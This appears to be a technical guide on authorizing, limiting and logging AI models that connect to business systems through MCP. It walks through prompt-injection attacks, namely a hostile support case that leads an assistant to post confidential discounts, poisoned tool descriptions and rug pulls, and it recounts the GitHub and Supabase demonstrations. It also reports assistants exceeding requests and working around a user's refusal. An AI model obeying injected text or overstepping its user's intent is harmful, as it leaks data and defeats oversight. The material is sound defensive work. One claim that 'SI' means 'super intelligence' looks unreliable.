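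Forwarding the token also makes the records less reliable. Model Context Protocol warns that the server may be unable to tell one assistant from another, and that the API's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source. The proper arrangement, which takes more work, is for the MCP server to check the access token it receives and then call the API with a separate token issued by the API's own authorization server. The second token should still identify the manager, or the database can't apply her permissions.

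Binding an access token to one server doesn't stop a thief from using it at that server, so MCP recommends short token lifetimes. For assistants that can't keep a permanent secret, such as most desktop programs, the authorization server must also replace the refresh token after each use.

### How the assistant identifies itself

For an ordinary business integration, a developer fills in a form at the vendor and gets a client ID in advance. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) calls this pre-registration and still ranks it first when an assistant has such an ID. But MCP should also work when an assistant connects to a server that the assistant's developers have never heard of.

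Early versions of the protocol used Dynamic Client Registration. The assistant sends its name and return address to the authorization server and immediately receives a new client ID. Anyone can register this way and claim to be Claude. The records also pile up if every installed copy of an assistant registers itself, so a firm with 500 laptops can create 500 entries for one product.

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed using a web address as the client ID instead. The assistant's maker publishes a small file at that address:

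```
{"client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
 "client_name": "ExampleAssistant",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
 "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
 "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the `client_id` inside exactly matches the file's address, and sends codes only to a return address listed in the file. An impostor can copy the name but would need control of `assistant.example` to receive the code. The same client ID works at every authorization server that supports the method, and a vendor can admit only certain domains.

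This protection is much weaker for programs on the user's own computer. Their return address is usually `localhost`, meaning the computer itself, so a malicious program on the same machine can present the real assistant's client ID and wait at that address for the code. MCP requires the authorization server to show the host name of the return address on the approval page and recommends an extra warning for `localhost`, but few office workers will understand it.

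The method also makes the authorization server fetch an address that a stranger supplies. That address could point to a private administration page on the vendor's network, so the vendor has to block internal addresses. Hosted assistants face the same risk in step 2, because they fetch addresses that an unknown MCP server supplies.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommended client ID metadata documents and merely permitted dynamic registration. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, but *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which specifies the replacement, isn't a finished standard yet. Its July draft is two versions later than the one MCP cites. A vendor starting now should support metadata documents and pre-registration, and add dynamic registration only if its customers' assistants still need it.

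### When a server asks for consent only once

Dynamic registration can also create a confused deputy even when no access token is stolen. Suppose the ticketing vendor has no MCP server, and the leasing firm uses one from an integration company. Assistants connect to that server, which acts as a proxy and connects to the ticketing system under a single client ID of its own.

In September, the manager approved the proxy on the ticketing vendor's page, and the vendor left a cookie in her browser to record this. In December, an attacker registers a program with the proxy, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends her a link that starts a sign-in. When she clicks it, the ticketing vendor recognises the proxy's client ID and the cookie, so it skips the approval page and sends a code to the proxy without asking her. The proxy then issues its own code and sends it to the attacker,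 who exchanges it for an access token and can read support cases as the manager.

The attack works only if the ticketing vendor remembers earlier consent and the proxy uses a fixed client ID, lets programs register themselves, and doesn't ask for separate consent for each one. The missing consent is the easiest of these for the proxy's developers to fix. Before sending the manager to the ticketing vendor, the proxy must show her its own page with the program's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the code. This page is still necessary with metadata documents, since an attacker can publish one too.

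### Checking which server sent the code

An assistant with ten connectors may deal with ten authorization servers, and one of them could be dishonest. Duende Software (2026), which makes login software, explains that this is the condition for a mix-up attack. The attack could go like this:

1. The manager adds a connector from a dishonest company. The assistant begins a sign-in at that company's authorization server.
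2. The dishonest server redirects her browser to the database vendor's authorization server, with the assistant's client ID and the hash from the original link.
3. She sees the database vendor's genuine page and approves.
4. The database vendor sends a code to the assistant. The assistant still treats this as the dishonest company's sign-in, so it sends that company the code and the secret.
5. The dishonest company exchanges both for an access token to the customer database.

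PKCE doesn't help here because the assistant itself hands over the secret. To prevent the attack, the authorization server sends its issuer, `iss`, with the code, and the assistant compares it with the issuer it recorded in step 2 of the sign-in. In the attack, the assistant has recorded the dishonest company's issuer but receives the database vendor's, so it must discard the code.

Model Context Protocol (2026) made this comparison compulsory for assistants in July but only recommends that authorization servers send the issuer. If the issuer is missing, the assistant must reject the code only when the authorization server it has recorded for the connection has advertised that it sends one. A dishonest server won't advertise this, so the manager is protected only if the honest vendor sends its issuer. Every vendor therefore has good reason to send it before a later version requires it.

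Assistants must compare the two values character by character, so a stray slash at the end of one will make every sign-in fail.

### Azure DevOps and the missing registration

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's product for planning software projects, storing code and running builds. Its remote MCP server became generally available on 5 August 2026, eight days after the new version of the protocol came out. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) noted that Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't connect to it.

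Microsoft's Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server accepts logins only through Entra, the company's identity provider. Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio and several other Microsoft products could connect immediately. In Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), product manager Dan Hellem explained that some other assistants could not because they need either dynamic registration or metadata documents, and Entra supports neither.

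Pre-registration should get around this. Fox (2026) describes it as the only official option for an MCP server that uses Entra. When a reader asked about it, Hellem replied that Microsoft was still having trouble making it work for this server and hadn't meant to limit the server to its own products. InfoQ accepts this explanation, partly because Microsoft has promised to keep its local server equally capable. That seems reasonable, though the limit affects competing assistants the same way whether or not Microsoft intended it.

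New forms of registration might not be enough alone. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* noted in May that Entra's metadata omits the field that lists PKCE support, so an assistant that follows MCP's rules strictly has to stop. agentgateway, a program that sits between assistants and MCP servers, reports that Entra also rejects the `resource` value when sent with Entra's current style of scopes. MCP requires assistants to send that value to every authorization server, even those that don't support it.

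In early November, Microsoft's announcement still listed Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor as unable to connect and gave no date for a fix. Meanwhile, *Azure DevOps available in Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (Hellem, 2026) announced support in another Microsoft assistant. On 3 December, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added Azure DevOps to Copilot's connectors as a public preview. oaoage's *GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that users need an Entra account for it.

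A team that uses Claude Code can run the local server instead. According to Microsoft, that server accepts either an Entra login or a personal access token, a long-lived credential that a user creates by hand. The team must install and update the server on each computer and manage any tokens it uses. Alternatively, the team can put a proxy in front of Entra to handle registration. Fox reports that the Entra team discourages this because of the security risks, and such a proxy needs separate consent pages to prevent a confused deputy.

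An assistant can connect only if it, the vendor's server and the identity provider all support the same kind of registration. The MCP label doesn't guarantee that they do, and the only reliable check is to try the sign-in before buying.

### Letting the employer decide

Individual sign-in becomes tedious in a large company. If 200 employees each use six connectors, they have to complete 1,200 sign-ins. When an employee leaves, somebody may have to cancel their access at six vendors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* adds that people who see constant approval requests begin to accept them without reading them.

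Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP that became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the employer's identity provider. The employer's administrator chooses which groups of staff may use which connectors. The exchange then needs no approval page:

1. The manager signs in to her assistant through the firm's identity provider, as she does for her other work applications.
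2. The assistant asks the identity provider for access to the customer database's MCP server and includes proof of her sign-in.
3. The identity provider checks the firm's policy. If sales managers may use this connector, it returns a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
4. The assistant sends the ID-JAG to the database vendor's authorization server.
5. That server verifies the signature, finds the manager's account and returns an ordinary access token for the MCP server.

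A JWT is a signed block of data that anyone can check but nobody can alter unnoticed. The manager's ID-JAG might contain this:

```
{"iss": "https://login.leasingfirm.example",
 "sub": "employee-0417",
 "aud": "https://login.crm.example",
 "resource": "https://mcp.crm.example/mcp",
 "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
 "scope": "companies:read tasks:write",
 "iat": 1796634000,
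 "exp": 1796634300}
```

The first line names the firm's identity provider, and the second names the employee. `aud` identifies the authorization server that may accept the statement, so the ticketing vendor would have to reject it. The last two lines give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, here five minutes apart. The MCP server never receives the ID-JAG. A vendor must agree beforehand to accept statements from this identity provider, which is its main set-up task.

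The employer gains a single place to grant or refuse access, and new staff get their connectors at first login. According to Model Context Protocol, employees also can no longer connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, because the exchange leaves out the step where they would choose an account. All connectors are supposed to share one audit trail too, but it lists only decisions about access and doesn't show that the assistant created three tasks or changed a renewal date.

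The employer also can't use the extension to cancel an access token that a vendor has already issued. If the employer dismisses someone at 10:00 and the vendor issued a one-hour access token at 9:50, the assistant may keep working until 10:50 unless the vendor cancels the token. A refresh token could extend that access well beyond the hour. Employers should therefore ask vendors how long access lasts and whether they can end it on request.

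Even with the extension, an employee might still sign in directly from an assistant that lacks it, or use an API key, unless an administrator blocks both. The extension also doesn't check whether a particular request is sensible. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* makes a similar complaint about July's changes to MCP's core sign-in rules, which leave each company to check individual requests. The complaint is fair, though Tigera sells security software.

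Support was narrow at launch. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, under the product name Cross App Access. Anthropic supported it in Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft supported it in Visual Studio Code. The first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, and Slack was preparing to add support. In September, the Agentic AI Foundation described support for ID-JAG in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider that a company can run itself.

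Model Context Protocol also mentions Azure AD, Entra's former name, as an example of an identity provider, but the launch announcement doesn't list Entra among the providers that support the extension. Salesforce and ServiceNow weren't on the launch list either. If the leasing firm uses them, its managers should expect to sign in to each one separately until the vendors confirm otherwise.

### API keys and shared logins

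An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Somebody creates it in the vendor's settings and pastes it into a configuration file, which takes a few minutes and needs no authorization server. Many keys keep working until somebody deletes them. A key stored in a file can leak, and Farhan Shahnewaz of Microsoft, quoted by InfoQ, sees avoiding that risk as a main advantage of the Entra login.

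Sharing a login makes the problem worse. If eight salespeople use a CLI with the same login, the database gives them all the same permissions, and its history records every change under the same account. When one of them leaves, the firm has to replace the credential on the other seven laptops or accept that a former employee may still have a copy.

| Method | Revocation | Per-user identity | Set-up effort |
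|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth, with each user signing in | The user or an administrator can cut off one assistant, but has to do it at each vendor | Yes | One sign-in per user and connector; the vendor needs an authorization server that the assistant can use |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | The employer stops new access in one place; existing access tokens may work until they expire | Yes, and always the work account | High for the employer and vendor at first, almost none for employees |
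| Personal API key | The user or an administrator deletes the key, if they remember that it exists | Yes, but the vendor may not know which program is using it | A few minutes per user and product |
| Shared API key or CLI login | Deleting it cuts off everyone who uses it | No | A few minutes for the whole team |

A job that runs at night has no user to sign in, but it still shouldn't use an employee's login, because it would stop working when that employee leaves. If the vendor allows it, the job can use OAuth to get access tokens under its own identity. Otherwise, a separate API key with few permissions is an acceptable substitute. Salesforce's hosted MCP servers require a named user for every connection, so the leasing firm would have to run such a job through Salesforce's ordinary API.

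## Limiting and recording what a connected assistant does

Once the sales manager has signed in, her assistant holds an access token that the customer database accepts. The leasing firm must then decide how much of the database the assistant may reach and which actions should wait for her approval. It also needs records that show, months later, why a task exists or who moved a renewal date. These limits, approvals and records all depend on whose identity the assistant uses.

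### Three ways to identify an assistant

The simplest arrangement is for the assistant to act as its user, here the manager, with her permissions. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns against giving an assistant a password or running it under a user's local account, because nobody can show afterwards whether the person or the assistant acted. OAuth avoids the shared password and lets the vendor cut off the assistant without cutting off the manager, but the database's history still shows only her name unless the vendor also records the assistant's client ID.

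A shared service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Everyone who uses the assistant gets the account's permissions, so the account must have all the permissions its most senior user needs. A trainee who can open 200 companies on screen could then ask the assistant about all 9,000. As with a shared CLI login, it is harder to trace an action to one person or revoke one person's access. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical purchasing assistant that reuses an existing account with broad rights. It places orders that exceed its authority, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details. The investigators have chat transcripts, pieces of prompts and tool logs, none of which explains the events on its own. Nobody had been named as responsible for the assistant, and Bradshaw would change that first.

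The third way is to give the assistant its own identity, with its own credential and list of permissions. The history can then show "ExampleAssistant, for the sales manager", and the firm can remove either of them without affecting the other. This takes more administration, because somebody has to be responsible for each identity and delete it when the firm no longer needs it. The database must also check both the manager's permissions and the assistant's, or the trainee's problem returns.

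For a request like hers, it is best to identify both the person and the assistant on every call and check the permissions of both. The ID-JAG, the signed statement issued by an employer's identity provider, already names both. However, a client ID usually identifies a product rather than a particular conversation, so three conversations she has open at once look the same to the vendor.

Identifying assistants more precisely also reveals more about their users. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the subject came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, and asks what it means for the people behind the assistants. A ticketing vendor that receives both the assistant's and the user's identity could, for instance, learn which of a customer's employees rely most on an assistant.

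### Official guidance so far

In its August post, NIST recommends giving each assistant its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived access tokens with narrow scopes, and DPoP, which makes a stolen token useless without a secret key that the assistant keeps.

In much of its other work on the subject, NIST is still asking questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies in February whether an assistant's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to limit permissions when nobody can predict what the assistant will need. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses. Replies to a separate NIST request leaned the same way as the August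 post. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among the companies that want unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed, though at least Okta would sell more software if everyone agreed.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and on 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in its series on assistants' identities. The promised practice guide, with worked examples built in a laboratory, doesn't exist yet. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, offered a summary of the comments and a resource hub. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI.)

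The project covers assistants that a company manages itself and excludes external ones from untrusted sources. The eventual guide should therefore be useful to the leasing firm, but less so to a vendor deciding whether to admit an unfamiliar assistant.

### Overlapping permissions

An assistant should be able to do something only if four conditions all allow it:

```
effective rights = user's rights ∩ granted scopes
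                   ∩ administrator's policy ∩ enabled tools
```

The symbol ∩ means "overlap". Suppose a customer database has 9,000 companies. The manager can read 2,400 of them, because she kept access to three regions she used to cover. Her access token has the scopes `companies:read` and `tasks:write`. The firm's administrator limits assistants to the user's current region and forbids them to delete tasks. The only tools switched on are `create_task` and a search for contracts that renew within 90 days.

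| Limit applied | Companies the assistant can read | Companies it can edit | What it can do with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 9,000 | Create, edit, delete |
| The manager's rights | 2,400 | 1,500 | Create, edit, delete |
| Scopes | 2,400 | 0 | Create, edit, delete |
| Administrator's policy | 600 | 0 | Create, edit |
| Enabled tools | 45 | 0 | Create |

Her request needs 14 of the remaining 45 companies. The order of the limits doesn't change the last row, since each limit can only remove rights. The vendor's systems have to enforce all four limits on every call. If the list of enabled tools exists only in the assistant's settings, another program with the same access token can call the disabled tools.

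Without the last two limits, the assistant would inherit far more access than it needs. The manager hasn't opened a record from her old regions in two years, but she still has access to them. She would need more than 13 hours to open all 2,400 company records by hand, at 20 seconds each. An assistant that fetches 100 records per call, at half a second per call, could retrieve them all in 12 seconds.

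Because an assistant works quickly, it can also expose more information under the same permission. A user might have permission to look up the discount in any one contract, but a table of every discount in four regions would be valuable to a competitor. Booth and colleagues ask whether permission to read individual records should extend to an assistant's combined answer, and leave the question open.

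Even an assistant with tight permissions can do more than it was asked to do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described assistants that did so without exceeding their permissions. An assistant allowed to create a task for any of 45 companies can create 45 tasks when the manager wanted three.

### Limits that need no human attention

The easiest control is to separate reading from writing in both the scopes and the tools. But an ordinary scope such as `tasks:write` usually covers every kind of change to every task. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. If the assistant and the vendor both support it, the manager could grant a permission such as "create up to five tasks in this region today".

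The next controls are limits on the number of records and calls, which have to apply to totals. Even if a tool creates only one task per call, a model can mistakenly call it 600 times. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates an attack that splits a large payment into small ones. The attack succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when the policy also limited the total over a period.

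At the leasing firm, a limit of 30 new tasks per user per day would rarely inconvenience anyone but would soon stop an assistant stuck in a loop. A limit of 300 company records an hour would stretch the 12-second sweep of 2,400 records to about seven hours, long enough that somebody might notice. Both limits should count every call made for the manager across all her conversations, or she could double them by opening a second one.

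An assistant holds fewer permissions on an ordinary day if its connector requests them only when needed. The connector starts with `companies:read` and requests `tasks:write` when the manager first wants to create a task. But scopes accumulate, and after a few months the connector may hold every permission she has ever needed. A vendor can prevent this by making added scopes expire after an hour or a day.

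### Deciding when to ask a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software blocks the forbidden actions, runs the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person for approval. The leasing firm might forbid assistants to delete company records, let them search and create tasks freely, and require approval before they change renewal dates or email buyers.

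This leaves the riskiest permitted actions to a person who may be busy or bored. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well people do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Yan fixed the main analysis in advance. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. There were three groups:

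- The first had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40% of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.
- In the second, a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had reviewed the actions first. It let eight run and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. People then approved 46% of those seven.
- The third wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

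The second result is the most useful for designing an assistant. The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten without letting any unrequested action run by itself, so the failures came from people's answers. The third result is the most surprising, because 60% of all unrequested actions in that group ran, and a person had approved nine in ten of those. Perhaps people who have already written rules feel that they have done their checking, but the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also added participants to that group after the random assignment had ended.

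Some approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while 35% let it read private messages. Participants may also have been less cautious than they would be with their own money, since nothing real was at stake.

Only "never" rules reliably blocked an action. A company has an advantage over a private user here, because an administrator can think these rules through in advance and set them for everybody. The administrator should assign tools to rules by hand, or at least check the assignments, because when Yan had a model sort tools by their likely consequences, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

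### What an approval request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of approval requests. In one example, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the assistant made the file.

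The same thing could happen at the leasing firm. If the assistant pastes a buyer's private complaint from the ticketing system into a task title, everyone who can see the task in the customer database can read it. `create_task` is a permitted tool, and a prompt that shows only the tool's name won't reveal the problem.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version of the request, judged six unsafe and six legitimate actions apiece.

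| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in a short statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

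More information helped, but people took longer and refused a few more legitimate actions. The short statement of the combined effect may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Hossain and colleagues didn't fix their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

They also tried software that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instruction. With one assistant, this reduced the share of unsafe actions that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, while interfering slightly with legitimate work. The figure isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' results, but it is another reason to let software enforce any rule that someone can state precisely.

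### Approval fatigue

Neither experiment measured whether users read requests before approving them, and sessions of 11 and 20 minutes are too short to show what happens after months of daily prompts. The eight-second decisions in Yan's study are at most suggestive evidence for the common claim that users approve requests without reading them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives better evidence that people get tired of prompts. It examined 290 reports about assistants and users' files, and weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the assistant act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how common such habits are, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong. NIST compares prompt fatigue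 to an attack in which a thief triggers sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one to make them stop.

Showing fewer approval prompts helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a policy that prompted the user only about payment amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without a prompt. The size of the fatigue effect was assumed, so the exact figure means little. On harmless tasks, the designs that tied each approval to a specific effect averaged 0.75 prompts per task, and the assistant still finished all 97 tasks. One well-chosen prompt for the manager's whole request is therefore a realistic target.

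### Previews, refusals and undo

That prompt could show a preview: "Create three tasks, for Norden Freight and two other companies, due 11 December. No other records will change." The full list should be one click away. Her approval should cover those exact arguments, and the application should prompt her again if the model changes any of them. Approving a general plan before the assistant has identified the companies involved is less safe.

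*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, and that detailed previews appear mostly for file edits. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. The manager could then approve a new task quickly and take longer over an email.

A refusal may not stop an assistant, because assistants tend to look for another method when a user denies permission. That is helpful if the user objected only to the method, but unwelcome if she objected to the goal. If the manager refuses to let the assistant create a task for one company, it might put the reminder in the company's description field instead. The application should tell the model whether she rejected the method or the goal, and the permission prompt may need separate buttons for "not this way"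 and "don't do this".

For actions that are easy to reverse, undo is often better than approval, because the manager doesn't have to do anything when the assistant is right. The database has to keep the old values and group the changes by request, so that she can remove all three tasks together. Undo also has to check for later edits. If a colleague has corrected a renewal date since the assistant changed it, restoring the original value would erase the correction. Undo can't recall an email or invoice that has already gone out.

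### Reconstructing what happened

Now imagine that in January someone finds that Norden Freight's renewal date moved from 3 January to 30 January on the day of the manager's request. To explain the change, the firm needs to know who asked for what, which tool the model called with which arguments, why the system allowed it, whether anyone approved it, and what the record contained before and after. For one of the follow-up tasks, the database vendor's part of that record might look like this:

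```
{"time": "2026-12-07T09:14:32Z",
 "user": "employee-0417",
 "assistant": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
 "trace_id": "7d3e0a5b91c84f26a0b7e1d95c3f4a68",
 "tool": "create_task",
 "arguments": {"company_id": "C-1042",
               "title": "Call before renewal", "due": "2026-12-11"},
 "allowed_by": ["tasks:write", "assistant-policy-3"],
 "approval": "not required",
 "record": "T-5518", "before": null, "after": "created"}
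```

The vendor should identify the assistant by its access token rather than by the name in the request's `_meta` block, which the assistant supplies itself. The software that ran the call should also write the log, since the model's closing summary to the manager may omit a mistake the model did not detect.

The manager's request is in the assistant maker's records, not in this entry. The ticketing vendor has a record of the case searches, and the identity provider has a record of the decision to grant access. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match the four sets of records by time and user, which becomes guesswork if the manager had two conversations open.

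The July 2026 version of MCP fixes the names of three fields that can carry such an identifier in `_meta`. The most important is `traceparent`:

```
"traceparent":
  "00-7d3e0a5b91c84f26a0b7e1d95c3f4a68-b1c2d3e4f5a60718-01"
```

The long string after the version number identifies the whole job, and the shorter one identifies the step that made this call. The last two digits show whether the sender is recording the trace. `tracestate` holds extra data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage` holds labels that travel with the request, such as a department name. These labels can reach every downstream system, so they shouldn't include buyers' names.

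Model Context Protocol explains that with these fields, monitoring software can show a tool call and everything it triggered as a single tree. That works well when one company runs all the parts. In the manager's case, the assistant's maker and two vendors each have their own monitoring systems, and her firm sees the whole tree only if all three export their data with the identifier intact. Monitoring systems also commonly keep only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks. Those traces can help find slow requests, but they can't explain a change from last winter, so vendors need a separate, complete audit log.

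MCP lets them decide what that log contains, and its deprecated logging feature was never an audit record. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a September 2026 analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Duraphe argues that companies can now control centrally which assistants reach which systems, but that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging what the assistants do there. The claim about tracing is too strong, given the July fields, but MCP does lack a logging standard. That gap matters more, because an identifier is useless without the records it would connect.

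Booth and colleagues raise the harder problem of how to make such logs tamper-proof and tie each action to the person who authorised it. A vendor can at least keep the log where neither the assistant nor its user can edit it. The log will contain buyers' data, so access to it needs limits too.

Official advice on responding to incidents is recent and voluntary. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA have listed ten practices for this, from preparation to reporting. Duraphe observes that most companies assume they could find out what an assistant did, until an incident forces them to look. The leasing firm can check before an incident by picking one task that an assistant created last month and asking both vendors and the assistant's maker for the records behind it.

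## Protecting against instructions hidden in business data

Permissions and logs work well when the assistant is doing what its user asked, but the assistant also reads text written by other people, which can change what it does. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the attack direct when the instructions come from the user and indirect when they arrive in other material, such as a database record. The sales manager has to worry about the indirect kind because she may never see the instructions.

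Business software is especially exposed because outsiders constantly add text to it. Buyers open support cases, job applicants fill in forms and strangers email the sales address. A company can't stop accepting such text without turning away business.

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Databases once had a similar problem, in which hostile text typed into a form became part of a command. Developers solved it by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. Language models have no such separation, because the assistant's standing rules, the manager's request, the tool catalogue and the support cases all enter the context window as one sequence of tokens. The application can label the cases as data, and model makers train their models to treat them that way. This training makes a model less likely to follow a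 hidden instruction but doesn't rule it out.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *MCP-38*, their catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the protocol doesn't enforce this boundary either. It probably couldn't, because even if MCP delivers a support case in a field marked as a result, the assistant still has to turn the case into text for the model.

Sometimes the data is supposed to contain instructions. If the manager tells her assistant to deal with the requests in her inbox, it has to work out which ones she would want it to carry out, and it can't tell that from a label.

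### A hostile support case

Suppose `search_companies` returns each contract's discount among its many extra fields. The ticketing vendor's server also has a tool called `add_case_reply`, which posts a reply that the buyer can read. An employee of Norden Freight would like to know what discounts other buyers get before negotiating the renewal. The attack could go like this:

1. The employee opens an urgent case about a broken forklift. Further down, the description includes a paragraph that looks like an internal procedure for handling the case, and one step is to reply with the terms of all current renewals.
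2. On Monday the manager makes her usual request. The assistant retrieves the 14 companies, with their discounts.
3. The assistant searches for urgent cases and receives five, with their full descriptions. The discounts and the hostile paragraph are now in the same context window.
4. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job and writes an `add_case_reply` request containing the list of discounts.
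5. The ticketing server checks the access token, which is valid, meant for this server and allows replies. The manager has permission to reply to this case, so the server posts the list.
6. The model creates the three follow-up tasks and tells the manager that they are ready.

Data was stolen even though every call was properly authorised. The assistant acted as a confused deputy, so nobody needed to steal an access token. Each vendor received an ordinary request from a user with the right permissions. Only the assistant's own software could detect that data from one vendor's system was going into a reply in the other's. An approval prompt at step 4 might have stopped the theft if it had shown the text of the reply and the manager had read it.

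### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data when an assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". Here, the discounts are the private data, the case description is the untrusted content, and the reply tool can send data out.

The route by which stolen data leaves is often easy to overlook. The assistant could display an image whose web address contains the data, and loading the image would send that address to the attacker's server. The data could also leave through a search in another company's system. An administrator has to consider all of an assistant's connectors together, because a customer database and a ticketing system that are safe separately can become unsafe when the same assistant uses both.

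The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to do damage needs just untrusted content and an assistant that can change something. For example, a hidden instruction could move Norden Freight's renewal date without sending any data out.

### Hostile tool descriptions

An attacker who runs an MCP server can put instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads, without planting text in a record. Suppose the manager adds a free connector that looks up company logos. The manager sees only its harmless name, but the description of its only tool could contain an instruction to include the list of renewals with every lookup. The description could also affect how the model uses the database vendor's tools, even if the model never calls the logo tool, because all the descriptions are in the same context window.

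Shen and colleagues note that attackers can also hide instructions in the descriptions of individual arguments. In what they call a "rug pull", a server is harmless until the customer approves it, and then changes. A third trick is to give a malicious tool the same name as a trusted one. They included only threats demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use, and their evidence includes reports of poisoned descriptions in two public directories, Smithery and Glama.

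A customer can limit this risk by letting only administrators add connectors and by having the assistant store a fingerprint of each approved description. If the description changes, the assistant stops using the tool until someone has read the new version. Every legitimate improvement therefore needs a review too, which is manageable for ten connectors but probably not for a hundred.

### Demonstrations on GitHub, Supabase and Salesforce

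Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed the attack on GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up a user with one public project and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project, and they posted one with hidden instructions. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues. The assistant read the private projects and copied details, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a proposed change to the public project, where anyone could see them.

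Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many choose "Always Allow". The company also argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem in its server, because the code had no flaw and every tool worked as intended. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public projects for passwords and keys. This blocks a common way of stealing credentials, but it wouldn't detect salary data.

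The demonstration on Supabase was even closer to the sales manager's case. The security company General Analysis imagined a developer who asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read private tables and write their contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. Willison explained that the assistant used an account exempt from the database's row-level security, the rules about which rows each user may read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that MCP does not bypass those rules, but conceded that the server had higher privileges in this setup. Supabase knew of no customer whose data had leaked this way.

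Supabase pointed to three controls it had already added: a read-only mode, an option to limit access to one project, and a choice of which groups of tools to enable. Read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because it extracted data by writing it to the database. However, Supabase warned that prompt injection remains the main concern even in that mode. An assistant that can only read the database may still be able to send data out through an email connector.

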